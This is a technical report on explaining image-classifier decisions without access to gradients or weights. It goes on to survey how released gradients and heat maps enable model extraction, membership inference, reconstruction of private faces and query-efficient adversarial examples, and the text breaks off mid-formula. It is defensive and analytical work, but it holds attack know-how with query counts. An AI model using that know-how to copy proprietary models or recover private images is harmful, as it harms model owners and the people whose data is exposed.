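# Explaining one class decision of an image classifier without access to its gradients or weights

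## What is being explained, and what does an explainer need to see?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cow or sheep, or tumour or healthy tissue. Most classifiers in use today are deep neural networks, which are long calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using labelled examples. Nobody writes down a rule for telling cows from sheep, or can simply read one from the weights after training. So when a network classifies a black sheep as a cow, its users can't easily tell what in the picture led to that answer.

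The usual explanation of a class decision is a heat map, which scores each pixel or region of the image by its importance to that decision. Many well-known methods for making heat maps require access to the network's weights, the intermediate values it computes, or its gradients, which measure how an output responds to tiny changes. The operator of a safety-critical system may refuse this access because these details can help outsiders copy or attack the model. The explainer, the person or program that produces the explanation, can then only submit images and read the model's outputs.

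This report is about explaining a classifier's decision on a single image. Explaining a class in general is a separate task. For example, *UNBOX* (2026) presents a method that uses only output probabilities to find text descriptions that strongly activate a class, but those descriptions don't explain why the classifier assigned a particular photograph to that class.

### From pixels to class scores

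A classifier takes a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers. The classifier maps these numbers to one score per class, written $S_c(x)$ for class $c$ and image $x$. The label is the class with the highest score.

The raw scores, called logits, can take any value. Many networks then convert them into probabilities with the softmax function:

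$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so one class's probability can rise only if another's falls. Other classifiers score each class independently, which suits pictures with several objects. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) includes a photograph of two birds that a network scored 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person".

The choice between logit and probability affects the explanation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits to generate artificial images that score highly for a class, because a procedure can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of other classes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, preferred probabilities for heat maps. When they explained the class "cat" on a photograph of a dog and a cat, their method highlighted both animals with logits but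 separated them with probabilities. These results are compatible because a logit measures support for "cat", while a softmax probability measures support for "cat" relative to all the other classes, so evidence for the dog lowers it.

The target class is the class whose score the explainer tries to explain. It need not be the class with the highest score. For example, Wang and colleagues also made a sensible map for "tiger cat" on an image where the network gave that class 0.2% and "bull mastiff" 49.6%.

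### A toy classifier

A real network is too big to check by hand, so it helps to have a small one. Suppose an image has four regions, A, B, C and D, each a group of neighbouring pixels that we hide or show as one unit. The classifier has two independent class scores:

$$S_{\text{cow}} = 0.1 + 0.6\,[A \text{ and } B \text{ visible}] + 0.2\,[C \text{ visible}]$$

$$S_{\text{sheep}} = 0.1 + 0.7\,[C \text{ or } D \text{ visible}]$$

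A square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The "or" is inclusive, so seeing both C and D adds 0.7 only once.

With the full image, the cow score is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.9 and the sheep score is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, so the label is "cow". A mask is a pattern that determines which parts of the image are hidden. If a mask hides only B, the cow score loses the 0.6 that requires both A and B, and drops to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The sheep score stays at 0.8, so the label changes to "sheep".

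(With a real image, something has to fill the hole where B was. Black, grey and a blurred copy of the image are common choices for this filler, called the baseline. The toy classifier assumes the problem away by treating a hidden region as simply absent.)

### Five levels of access

What an explainer can learn from that masked image depends on what the system returns. From least to most:

1. the label only
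2. the class scores
3. the class scores and the input gradients
4. the activations, meaning the network's intermediate values
5. the full weights

The order of access levels is only approximate in the middle, because an operator could release either gradients or activations without the other. Scores determine the label, and anyone with the weights and the network's design can compute everything else.

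In the toy example, an explainer that sees **only the label** can tell that "cow" turns into "sheep" when B disappears, but not how far either score moved. That is still enough to search for a part of the image that keeps the label. ReX, a tool discussed in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023), ranks parts of an image by their responsibility for the classification, then greedily builds a small explanation from the ranking. In principle, a search like this needs only the label.

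**Class scores.** Here the explainer also sees the cow score fall from 0.9 to 0.3 while the sheep score does not change. RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, uses these scores. It hides random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the target class with a high score. On a photograph of several sheep, its map for "cow" highlighted the black one.

An input gradient is the rate at which a class score changes as each pixel value changes slightly. Software computes it by backpropagation, a single backward sweep through the network's layers that gives the rate for every pixel.

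Simonyan and colleagues motivate the plain gradient map with a linear classifier, whose score is $w^T x + b$. There the size of each entry of $w$ tells how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ one can approximate it by a linear function whose coefficients are the gradient:

$$S_c(x) \approx w^T x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

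The heat map shows the largest absolute value of $w$ across the three colour channels at each pixel. It takes very little compute to produce, but it has two well-known problems.

One is noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the gradient can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient map, repeat this $n$ times and average:

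$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

In comparisons made by eye, noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies changed little. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a raw map might accurately show what the network uses, in which case the smoother map looks better but is less accurate.

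The other problem is that the gradient is zero wherever the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map assigns $x$ no importance, although the output depends only on $x$.

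Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ (for images, often all black) to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the credits of all pixels sum to the score of the image minus the score of the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient calls.

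If the baseline is black, however, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so a black ball on a white background gets no credit however much the network relies on it. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), every method that divides a prediction among input features has to make some assumption about what to compare the input with or how to perturb it.

**Activations.** A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, produces a stack of small grids at each layer. Each grid, or feature map, records where in the image some learned pattern appears, and its values are activations. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), combines the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer into one heat map:

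$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a feature map. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average gradient of the logit with respect to map $k$, and the ReLU keeps only the places that support the target class. The result is coarse (14 by 14 cells for the VGG network), but it separates a cat from a dog in the same photograph. The method needs gradients of the logit with respect to an internal layer, so an interface that returned only input gradients would not be enough.

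Score-CAM uses activations, as Grad-CAM does, but not gradients. It stretches each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the places where the map is active stay bright. Then it runs the classifier on the result. The rise in the target score over a baseline image sets that feature map's weight in the final sum. Wang and colleagues dropped the gradients because of a case in which Grad-CAM gave its highest weight to the feature map that raised the score least when used as a mask.

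One test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs kept only the half of each image that a method ranked highest and measured the average percentage drop in the target score. The drop was 31.5% for Score-CAM, 47.8% for Grad-CAM and 47.0% for RISE. The test somewhat favoured Score-CAM over Grad-CAM, because it scores masked images and Score-CAM sets its weights the same way. Score-CAM needs one run of the classifier per feature map.

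Methods at this level also depend on the network's design. Transformers, which now compete with convolutional networks, split the image into patches and have no feature maps of the convolutional kind. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* that the designer of a method for transformers must therefore decide whether to follow attention weights, relevance scores or something else. An explainer that only submits images works the same way on both kinds of network.

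Layer-wise relevance propagation needs the network's full weights. It starts at the output and distributes the score backward, layer by layer. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes how each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to each one's activation times the connecting weight.

More access to a network does not always produce a better explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues show that a method that uses a network's internals can give different maps for two networks that return the same output on every possible input, because its result depends on how each network arranges its calculation. A method that uses only outputs cannot have this problem.

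### What "black-box" means, and what it does not

This report calls a method query-only, or non-intrusive, if the explainer only submits images and reads labels or scores, without opening or altering the system. White-box methods need gradients, activations or weights. *Concepts of Saliency and Explainability in AI*, the guide to the XAITK software toolkit, makes a similar distinction, describing white-box methods as ones that require someone to alter the system to expose its model.

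A target-specific explanation is made for a chosen target class and changes when the target changes. Many maps are not target-specific. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass, gives nearly the same map for "cat" and "dog".

Query-only methods are more commonly called "black-box", but papers use that term inconsistently. Petsiuk and colleagues call RISE a true black-box method, though it uses class probabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) instead classifies log-probabilities as "grey-box" access, along with activations, while *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024) notes that a black box may return no probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, to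 mean access to a deployed system's logs and prompts but not the model's internals.

Method papers use "black box" inconsistently too. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, offer a framework for "any black box algorithm", but their image method uses the classifier's gradients to find its mask, as Wei, Chang and colleagues point out in *Explain Black-box Image Classifications Using Superpixel-based Interpretation*. Nielsen and colleagues use the term for any model too opaque to understand unaided, even if its owner has all the weights. It is therefore safer to check what information a method uses from the classifier than to rely on the "black box" label.

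### When gradients are missing anyway

It would be a mistake to think that only a secretive operator creates this problem. Often the gradients are just not there.

One example is quantisation, which makes a network smaller and faster by storing its numbers in 8 bits instead of 32. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, its quantised operators support only the forward pass, from image to score. A team that still has the 32-bit original can compute gradients on that version, but would then be explaining a slightly different function from the one in use.

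Compiled networks raise a similar problem. Engineers often export a trained network to a format designed to run quickly, such as ONNX, and *ONNXExplainer* (2023) needed its own automatic differentiation to explain networks in that format. OpenVINO, a toolkit for running trained networks, offers white-box explanations, which insert an extra branch into the model, and black-box explanations, which leave the model unchanged but need many more runs. Inserting a branch is a significant change if the model has already been certified without it.

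A customer who uses a vendor's classifier through a web interface sees only what the interface returns, which rarely includes a gradient.

Finally, some systems have no useful gradient to release. Cai and Wunder (2023) note in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* that backpropagation methods do not carry over to tree-based models without adjustment. The same is true of a pipeline in which a neural network feeds a hard threshold or a hand-written rule, because the final output changes in jumps. The toy classifier's cow score also jumps, dropping by 0.6 as soon as B disappears, so there is no slope for a gradient to measure.

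## What does a released gradient give away?

Many classifiers have gradients, and their operators must decide whether to release them. An input gradient depends on the network's weights as well as on the image, so every released gradient reveals something about the network. Someone who collects enough gradients might copy the network (model extraction) or work out whether a given record was in its training data (membership inference). Someone who obtains another user's heat map might reconstruct the image it was made from. Researchers have demonstrated all of these attacks, mostly on small images, and some of the demonstrations are much more worrying than others.

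Part of the problem is how many numbers a gradient contains. A classifier with ten classes that returns only a label reveals at most about 3.3 bits per query. A class score is a single number, but its input gradient has as many numbers as the image, which is more than 150,000 for an image of common size. These numbers may not all be useful to someone copying the model, but in the simplest models they are the weights that the owner wants to keep secret.

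### From one gradient to a whole model

The linear model $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ has the gradient (3, −2) at every input, so a single gradient query reveals the whole model. An outsider who sees only scores needs more queries. Submitting (1, 1) returns the score 1, which fits infinitely many pairs of weights, and it takes a well-chosen second query to determine them. In general, it takes $d$ scores to determine a linear model with $d$ inputs.

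Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, start from this case. Adding a final step that squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1 does not protect the model. If $f(x) = \sigma(w^\top x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, then

$$\nabla f(x) = f(x)\,\big(1 - f(x)\big)\,w$$

and an outsider who sees both the score and the gradient can divide one by the other to get $w$. For a model of this kind that reads handwritten digits of 784 pixels, one such query does the work of 784 queries that return only the score.

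Neural networks are harder because they are not linear. Milli and colleagues analyse a network with one layer of $h$ hidden units between the input and the output, each followed by a ReLU:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i^\top x,\ 0)$$

Hidden unit $i$ has its own weight vector $A_i$. If $A_i^\top x$ is positive, the unit is active and passes the value on, multiplied by $w_i$. Otherwise it outputs zero and has no effect on the score. The gradient is therefore a sum over the active units only:

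$$\nabla f(x) = \sum_{i\,:\,A_i^\top x > 0} w_i A_i$$

Each unit switches on or off along a flat boundary, and the $h$ boundaries divide the input space into cells. Inside a cell the same units stay active, so the gradient is constant. When the input crosses a boundary, one unit's term enters or leaves the sum, and the gradient jumps by that unit's weights.

A small example shows how much this gives away. Let

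$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2\max(x_1, 0) - 3\max(x_2, 0)$$

The gradient is (2, −3) where both inputs are positive and (0, −3) where only $x_2$ is positive. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the unit that takes $x_2$ as input and leaves (2, 0), the contribution of the unit that takes $x_1$. A score, by contrast, combines the contributions of both units.

(The jump does not show on which side of the boundary the unit is active, since $2\max(-x_1, 0)$ would produce the same one. Milli and colleagues resolve this with another $2h$ queries and a set of linear equations.)

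Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, this approach recovers a function identical to $f$ in

$$O\!\left(h \log \frac{h}{\delta}\right)$$

queries that return both the gradient and the value of $f$. The factor $h$ is there because there are $h$ units to find. The logarithm comes from searching for each boundary by repeatedly halving an interval. The number of inputs $d$ does not appear. Without gradients it does, because the network has $dh + h$ weights and each query returns only one number, so an outsider needs at least on the order of $dh$ queries. For 1,000 hidden units and a picture of 150,528 numbers, and ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 7,000 queries against 150 million.

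The theorem compares queries that return gradients with queries that return the exact value of $f$, which is a score, although people often describe it as a comparison between gradients and labels. An interface that returns only a label gives the copier even less information than one that returns the score.

The theorem requires exact gradients, a single hidden layer, and linearly independent weight vectors $A_i$. The last condition rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. Milli and colleagues left open whether the result extends to networks with even one more layer. The image classifiers in use today have many layers, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

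### Copying image classifiers in practice

In their experiments, Milli and colleagues used a much simpler method that works for a network of any shape. They trained one new network to match the original's predictions on a set of images, and another to match both its predictions and its gradients. They then measured how accurately each copy classified 10,000 test images.

Copying small networks took far fewer queries with gradients than without. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries without gradients. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, copying the same type of network took 100 gradient queries, compared with 10,000 queries without gradients.

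For VGG11 and ResNet-18, which are closer to the networks people actually deploy, gradients reduced the number of queries needed to reach 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 only about tenfold, compared with a thousandfold for a single-layer network and a hundredfold for a small convolutional one. ResNet-18 is small by current standards, and a 224 by 224 pixel image has 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image. Extrapolating from three points would be risky in either direction, but these experiments don't support the claim that gradients would give a hundredfold saving on a large modern classifier.

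Someone copying a network may not know its design. Gradients still gave a tenfold saving when Milli and colleagues copied a ResNet-18 into a VGG11, but helped very little when they copied a VGG11 into a ResNet-18.

Gradients helped most when the copier had no suitable images and submitted random noise instead. On MNIST, 10 gradient queries with noise produced a copy of the convolutional network with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 queries without gradients produced one with 71%. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding figures were 50% and 11%, where guessing would give 10%. Even when the input is meaningless, a gradient shows how the network responds to small changes in it, whereas a prediction on noise gives the copier very little information.

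### Copying without any images

Valuable models are often trained on data that nobody else can collect, such as medical scans. Researchers have therefore studied how an attacker could copy a model without starting with any images. In this attack, called data-free model extraction, a generator network makes artificial images on which the copy and the original disagree, and the copy learns from the original's answers.

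Improving the generator requires knowing how the disagreement would change if each pixel changed, which depends on the original's input gradient. A copier without access to gradients has to estimate them from additional queries. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) covers the case where a service returns the gradients as explanations, so the copier doesn't have to estimate them. The generator then learns exactly as it would if the copier had the original network's weights.

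*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, gives the results on CIFAR-10. With gradients, the copy reached 81.13% accuracy after 2.5 million queries. The same attack without gradients needed 20 million queries to reach that accuracy. With gradients and 20 million queries, the copy reached 91.61%.

That eightfold saving may be overstated, because it depends on how well the attack without gradients performed. *MEGEX* gives slightly different figures for 20 million queries, 92.3% with gradients and 80.6% without. It also notes that the inventors of the gradient-free attack had reported 88.1% for it, and the saving would be smaller when measured against that result.

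The attack also assumes that each reply contains the gradient of every class score. On CIFAR-10, that is ten maps per query, or 30,720 numbers in total. A service that explains one target class at a time would release a tenth as many per query.

At ten queries per second, 2.5 million queries would take almost three days without a pause, and 20 million would take more than three weeks. Even the attack that used 2.5 million made 50 queries for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. An operator that charges for queries, limits them per customer or monitors its traffic has a good chance of stopping or deterring such an attack. Oksuz and colleagues think that raw gradients can spare an attacker a major part of the effort, but they don't treat the result as evidence that every interface that returns gradients is easy to exploit.

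This reassurance applies to a classifier behind an interface that its operator controls, but not to one inside a phone, a camera or a car. Someone who holds the device can typically make unlimited queries at no extra cost, according to *Data-Free Model Extraction*, a project page from Worcester Polytechnic Institute.

### Does processing the gradient protect the model?

Few services would return the raw gradient, because it makes a noisy heat map. They are more likely to return a map that combines many gradients, such as SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. Whether this processing removes the information needed to copy the model depends on the attack.

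Milli and colleagues found that their copies of a model learned about as well from SmoothGrad maps as from raw gradients, even though the researchers had chosen the SmoothGrad settings that produced the best-looking maps.

Miura, Shibahara and Yanai's 2022 follow-up to *MEGEX*, which has the same title, found the opposite for data-free copying on CIFAR-10. The original network was 95.54% accurate. After 20 million queries, raw gradients had produced an accurate copy, but SmoothGrad maps averaged over 25 noisy versions of each image had produced one with only about 60% accuracy. Accuracy was about 40% with 10 noisy versions or just one, and Integrated Gradients did no better.

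The results probably differ because the two attacks use the gradient differently. The copiers in Milli and colleagues' main experiments had real images, and the gradient was an additional target for the copy to match. In the data-free attack, the gradient steers the generator, so an inaccurate gradient steers it towards the wrong images. Averaging over a larger number of noisy images probably helped the copier because the gradient at each noisy image belongs to a slightly different picture, and averaging reduces this error.

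The processing in Integrated Gradients is reversible in principle. A ReLU network is linear near any image, so the maps of two almost identical images contain enough information to recover the raw gradient. Earlier attempts succeeded on networks of up to four layers but failed on ResNet-18. Miura and colleagues suspect that the regions where a deep network is linear are too small for the method to work. If so, depth protected ResNet-18, and the operator of a shallow network should not rely on Integrated Gradients to hide the raw gradient.

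Easier tasks needed less accurate gradients. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, SmoothGrad maps were good enough to produce an accurate copy, though Integrated Gradients still failed. Oksuz and colleagues write that both methods were useful on that dataset in MEGEX, which does not match the 2022 experiments. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, every version of the attack succeeded, including one whose generator never learned anything, so that test can't show whether the explanations helped.

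Some processing does little to hide the gradient. A common variant of the gradient map multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The person who submitted the image knows those values and can divide by them to recover the gradient, except where a pixel is zero.

Other kinds of heat maps can also help someone copy a model, but the reported gains are smaller. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yan and colleagues trained copies on heat maps as well as predictions. Maps made by four methods raised the copy's accuracy by up to 9.25 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100, but by less than 2 points on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

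So a map that looks clearer to a person may be either more or less useful to someone copying the model. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on whether the explanation preserves the quantity that an attack needs.

### Was this image in the training set?

Membership inference threatens the people in the training data more than the owner of the model. If a hospital trained a classifier only on scans of cancer patients, learning that someone's scan was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

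In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) asked whether gradient explanations make it easier to tell if an example was in the training data. They reasoned that training pushes the decision boundary, where the label changes from one class to another, away from the training examples. The gradient is large near the boundary and small far from it, where the classifier is confident and small changes to the input barely change its scores. An unusually small gradient therefore suggests that the example was in the training data.

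They measured this with the variance of the explanation $\phi$, which they define as a sum over its $n$ entries:

$$\text{Var}(\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\phi_i - \mu)^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i$$

The attacker guesses "member" if the variance is below some threshold. Summing the absolute values of the entries worked equally well, which suggests that the attack depends on the size of the gradient. An attacker can choose the threshold by training a similar network (a shadow model) on similar data and using the threshold that works best on it. Shokri and colleagues also computed the best possible threshold for each target network, as a worst case. Half of the examples in each test were members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

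The attack worked on two datasets, one of shopping records and one of hospital stays in Texas. It failed on both image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because the gradient's variance fluctuated too much between images. A network trained to recognise members from the whole gradient, rather than only its variance, also did very poorly on CIFAR-10.

Overfitting explains part of this pattern. A network overfits when it does much better on its training examples than on new ones, and the attack became more accurate as Shokri and colleagues trained their networks for longer. The network for the Texas data had 98% accuracy in training and 52% on new records. A network that predicted people's incomes had 85% on both, and the attack on it was no better than guessing. But overfitting alone was not enough for the attack to work. The CIFAR-100 network overfitted the most, with 97% in training and 29%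 on new images, yet its gradients did not reveal which images it was trained on.

The relationship between gradient size and membership also depends on the number of input features. In experiments with artificial data, there was almost no relationship below about 100 features. One appeared between roughly 1,000 and 10,000 features and weakened as the number grew further. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has far more features than the experiments covered.

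These results are for raw gradients. Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation gave similar, slightly weaker results, while SmoothGrad gave the attacker no advantage over guessing. So for several years it was reasonable to think that explanations of image classifiers revealed little about membership, and nothing after smoothing.

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) challenges both beliefs. The researchers tested 15 explanation methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. They trained an attack network on whole explanations from a shadow model, then applied it to explanations from the target model. The attacker saw no labels or scores.

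They also measured the percentage of training images that the attack correctly identifies when it wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other images, which is a more demanding measure than average accuracy. Guessing would score 0.1%. The table gives this percentage for five kinds of map, with default settings and after Ben Hmida and colleagues modified the maps to reduce leakage.

| Explanation | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, modified | Traffic signs, default | Traffic signs, modified |
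|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 5.24 | 0.06 | 5.84 | 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 10.38 | 0.84 | 6.31 | 0.76 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 10.94 | 1.34 | 6.64 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.88 | 0.34 | 43.52 | 15.88 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad leaked about twice as much as the plain gradient. Grad-CAM, the coarsest map in the table, leaked least on both datasets but still reached 6.78 on CIFAR-100. Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.74 for Grad-CAM on traffic signs. Some methods that only query the classifier also leaked heavily.

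This test's conditions favoured the attacker, and one of them casts some doubt on the numbers. Ben Hmida and colleagues first tried the usual set-up, in which the shadow model's training images and the unfamiliar images come from the same source. No method they tested that way on CIFAR-10 scored above 0.52%. They got the much higher figures after taking the unfamiliar images from a different source and keeping the best of 20 runs. An attack network trained like that may partly be learning to tell the two sources apart, which is easier than recognising members among similar images.

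The shadow model's training images were also a subset of the target's, so the attacker already had some of the private data. This overlap seems to matter less. When the researchers removed it, SmoothGrad fell from 10.38% to 5.72%, while Integrated Gradients rose from 4.88% to 5.2%.

For image classifiers, there is still only weak evidence that a released heat map adds much to what the scores already reveal to an attacker. *DeepLeak* shows only what explanations contain on their own. Shokri and colleagues found that combining explanations with predictions and losses (how wrong the prediction was, given the true label) worked no better than using the strongest of them alone. Oksuz and colleagues discuss a later attack, by Liu and colleagues, that used heat maps to choose which parts of an image to alter. It performed well on CIFAR-100, but a version without heat maps also did much better than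 older attacks.

The modifications in the table depend on the method. For methods with adjustable settings, such as SmoothGrad, Ben Hmida and colleagues searched for settings that leak less. For the others, such as the plain gradient, they cut off extreme values, set weak ones to zero and added random noise. They report that these changes reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95% and usefulness by an average of at most 3.3%.

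The figure for usefulness measures how much an explanation changes when the image changes slightly, with less change counting as better. A map that was the same for every picture would get a perfect score, so the figure doesn't show whether the modified maps still reveal what the classifier relied on, which is their purpose. The protection is also empirical, as the researchers acknowledge, and might not hold against a different attack.

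### Rebuilding a private picture from its heat map

Some attacks target the image that someone submitted for classification. That image does not have to be in the training data, so eliminating overfitting does not prevent these attacks.

*Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical system that recognises emotions from faces, perhaps to check whether a driver is drowsy. The system stores or transmits its predictions with heat maps, which people can use to dispute the predictions. An attacker gets these outputs from a data breach, an intercepted transmission or a social media post, but does not have the original photographs. The attacker can also query the classifier and has a separate set of face pictures.

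The attacker can do little with the predictions alone. A prediction over six emotions is just six probabilities, and the faces that Zhao and colleagues reconstructed from them were poor and looked much alike. A heat map can also show where the eyes and mouth are, which preserves something of the shape of a particular face.

The researchers trained networks to reconstruct a picture from its prediction and heat map. Their data included 24,120 photographs of facial expressions, resized to 128 by 128 pixels, and 30,000 photographs of celebrities at 256 by 256. These images are considerably larger than those in the extraction and membership experiments. The classifier got half of each dataset and the attacker got the other half. Heat maps made the reconstructions significantly better, especially if the attacking network kept the map's two-dimensional arrangement instead of flattening it into a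 list of numbers.

Making the map coarser is not a safe remedy here. Zhao and colleagues tested raw gradients, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. According to Ben Hmida and colleagues' summary of the study, maps based on activations revealed more than gradients did. Supplying Grad-CAM maps for several classes, to show users why the classifier did not choose another answer, increased the risk further.

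A heat map of a private photograph needs roughly the same protection as the photograph, including limits on who may see it and how long the system keeps it. Limiting queries does not protect against someone who has stolen a folder of old explanations. Showing the map only to the person who submitted the photograph, however, reveals nothing new about the photograph.

Some danger remained even when the target withheld its maps. Zhao and colleagues trained their own classifier, produced heat maps from it, and trained a network to predict such maps from the target's probabilities. With these predicted maps, the attack produced reconstructions almost as good as those from a target that released its own.

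## How much protection does withholding gradients give?

An operator worried about these attacks may allow only query-based explanations and never release gradients. This makes many attacks harder but prevents fewer of them than one might expect. Outsiders can approximate gradients from class scores, and a heat map made without gradients can still reveal something about the model or the picture.

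Grad-CAM needs gradients, but the operator can compute them on its own server and release only the finished map. For the VGG network, an outsider then receives 196 numbers per target class (14 by 14 cells) instead of the 150,528 numbers in an input gradient. The theorem about copying a network from its gradients no longer applies, because it requires exact input gradients. So an operator that wants to keep its weights secret can still use white-box methods, but an outside assessor would have to trust that the operator computed the map honestly.

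A coarse explanation map can still reveal the input image. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used Grad-CAM maps to reconstruct faces. Such a map can also help someone copy the model.

A query-only method can still have these problems. An outsider who runs one calculates the map from the classifier's replies, so the map gives them no information beyond those replies. But if the operator runs the same method and returns the map, a single reply can summarise thousands of runs of the classifier. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend that studies of model extraction state whether they count requests to the service or runs of the model.

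### What scores still give away

Take the linear model $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ again. At (1, 1) its score is 1, and at (1.1, 1) its score is 1.3. Dividing the difference of 0.3 by the step of 0.1 gives 3, which is the first entry of the gradient. In general,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x) \approx \frac{f(x + s\,e_j) - f(x)}{s}$$

where $s$ is a small step and $e_j$ changes only the $j$-th input. Repeating this for every input gives the whole gradient, at a cost of about $d$ queries for $d$ inputs.

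Milli and colleagues use this approximation to convert their algorithm into one that needs only scores. The number of queries rises from $O(h \log \frac{h}{\delta})$ to $O(dh \log \frac{h}{\delta})$. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is 150,528, so approximating a single gradient at ten queries per second would take more than four hours. Withholding gradients makes this attack much slower but does not prevent it.

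The factor $d$, the number of inputs, applies to recovering a complete gradient, though, and many attacks work with much less. When Milli and colleagues copied ResNet-18 in practice, having gradients reduced the number of queries by a factor of about ten, and the reduction in *MEGEX* was similar. Withholding gradients would therefore have made those copiers use roughly ten times as many queries, rather than $d$ times as many.

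Misleading a classifier can take even fewer queries. An adversarial example is a picture changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make the classifier give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, made such pictures using only a classifier's output probabilities. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they chose a wrong class at random and tried to make the network predict it. They succeeded for 99.2% of them, with an average of 24,780 queries each, about a sixth of the number needed to estimate one complete gradient for a 224 by 224 picture.

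They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned only some of its labels, with scores that seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits. Without copying the model, they got it to misclassify a picture of a rifle and to label a picture of skiers "dog". They demonstrated this only on individual pictures, using the service as it was in 2017. Still, the attacks show that a classifier can be misled even when its operator withholds gradients and some of the scores.

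A released heat map can make this kind of attack cheaper. Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, reduced the number of queries about tenfold when the service returned a gradient-based map. An attacker without gradients changes the picture slightly in random directions and observes the score. Most random directions reveal little, so the estimated gradient is noisy. Quan and colleagues mix each random direction $u$ with the map $e$, scaled to length 1:

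$$u_b = \sqrt{\lambda}\,u + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,e$$

Here $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means relying more on the map. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the variance of the estimate but introduces a bias of

$$(1-\lambda)^2\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2\,(1-\cos^2\theta)$$

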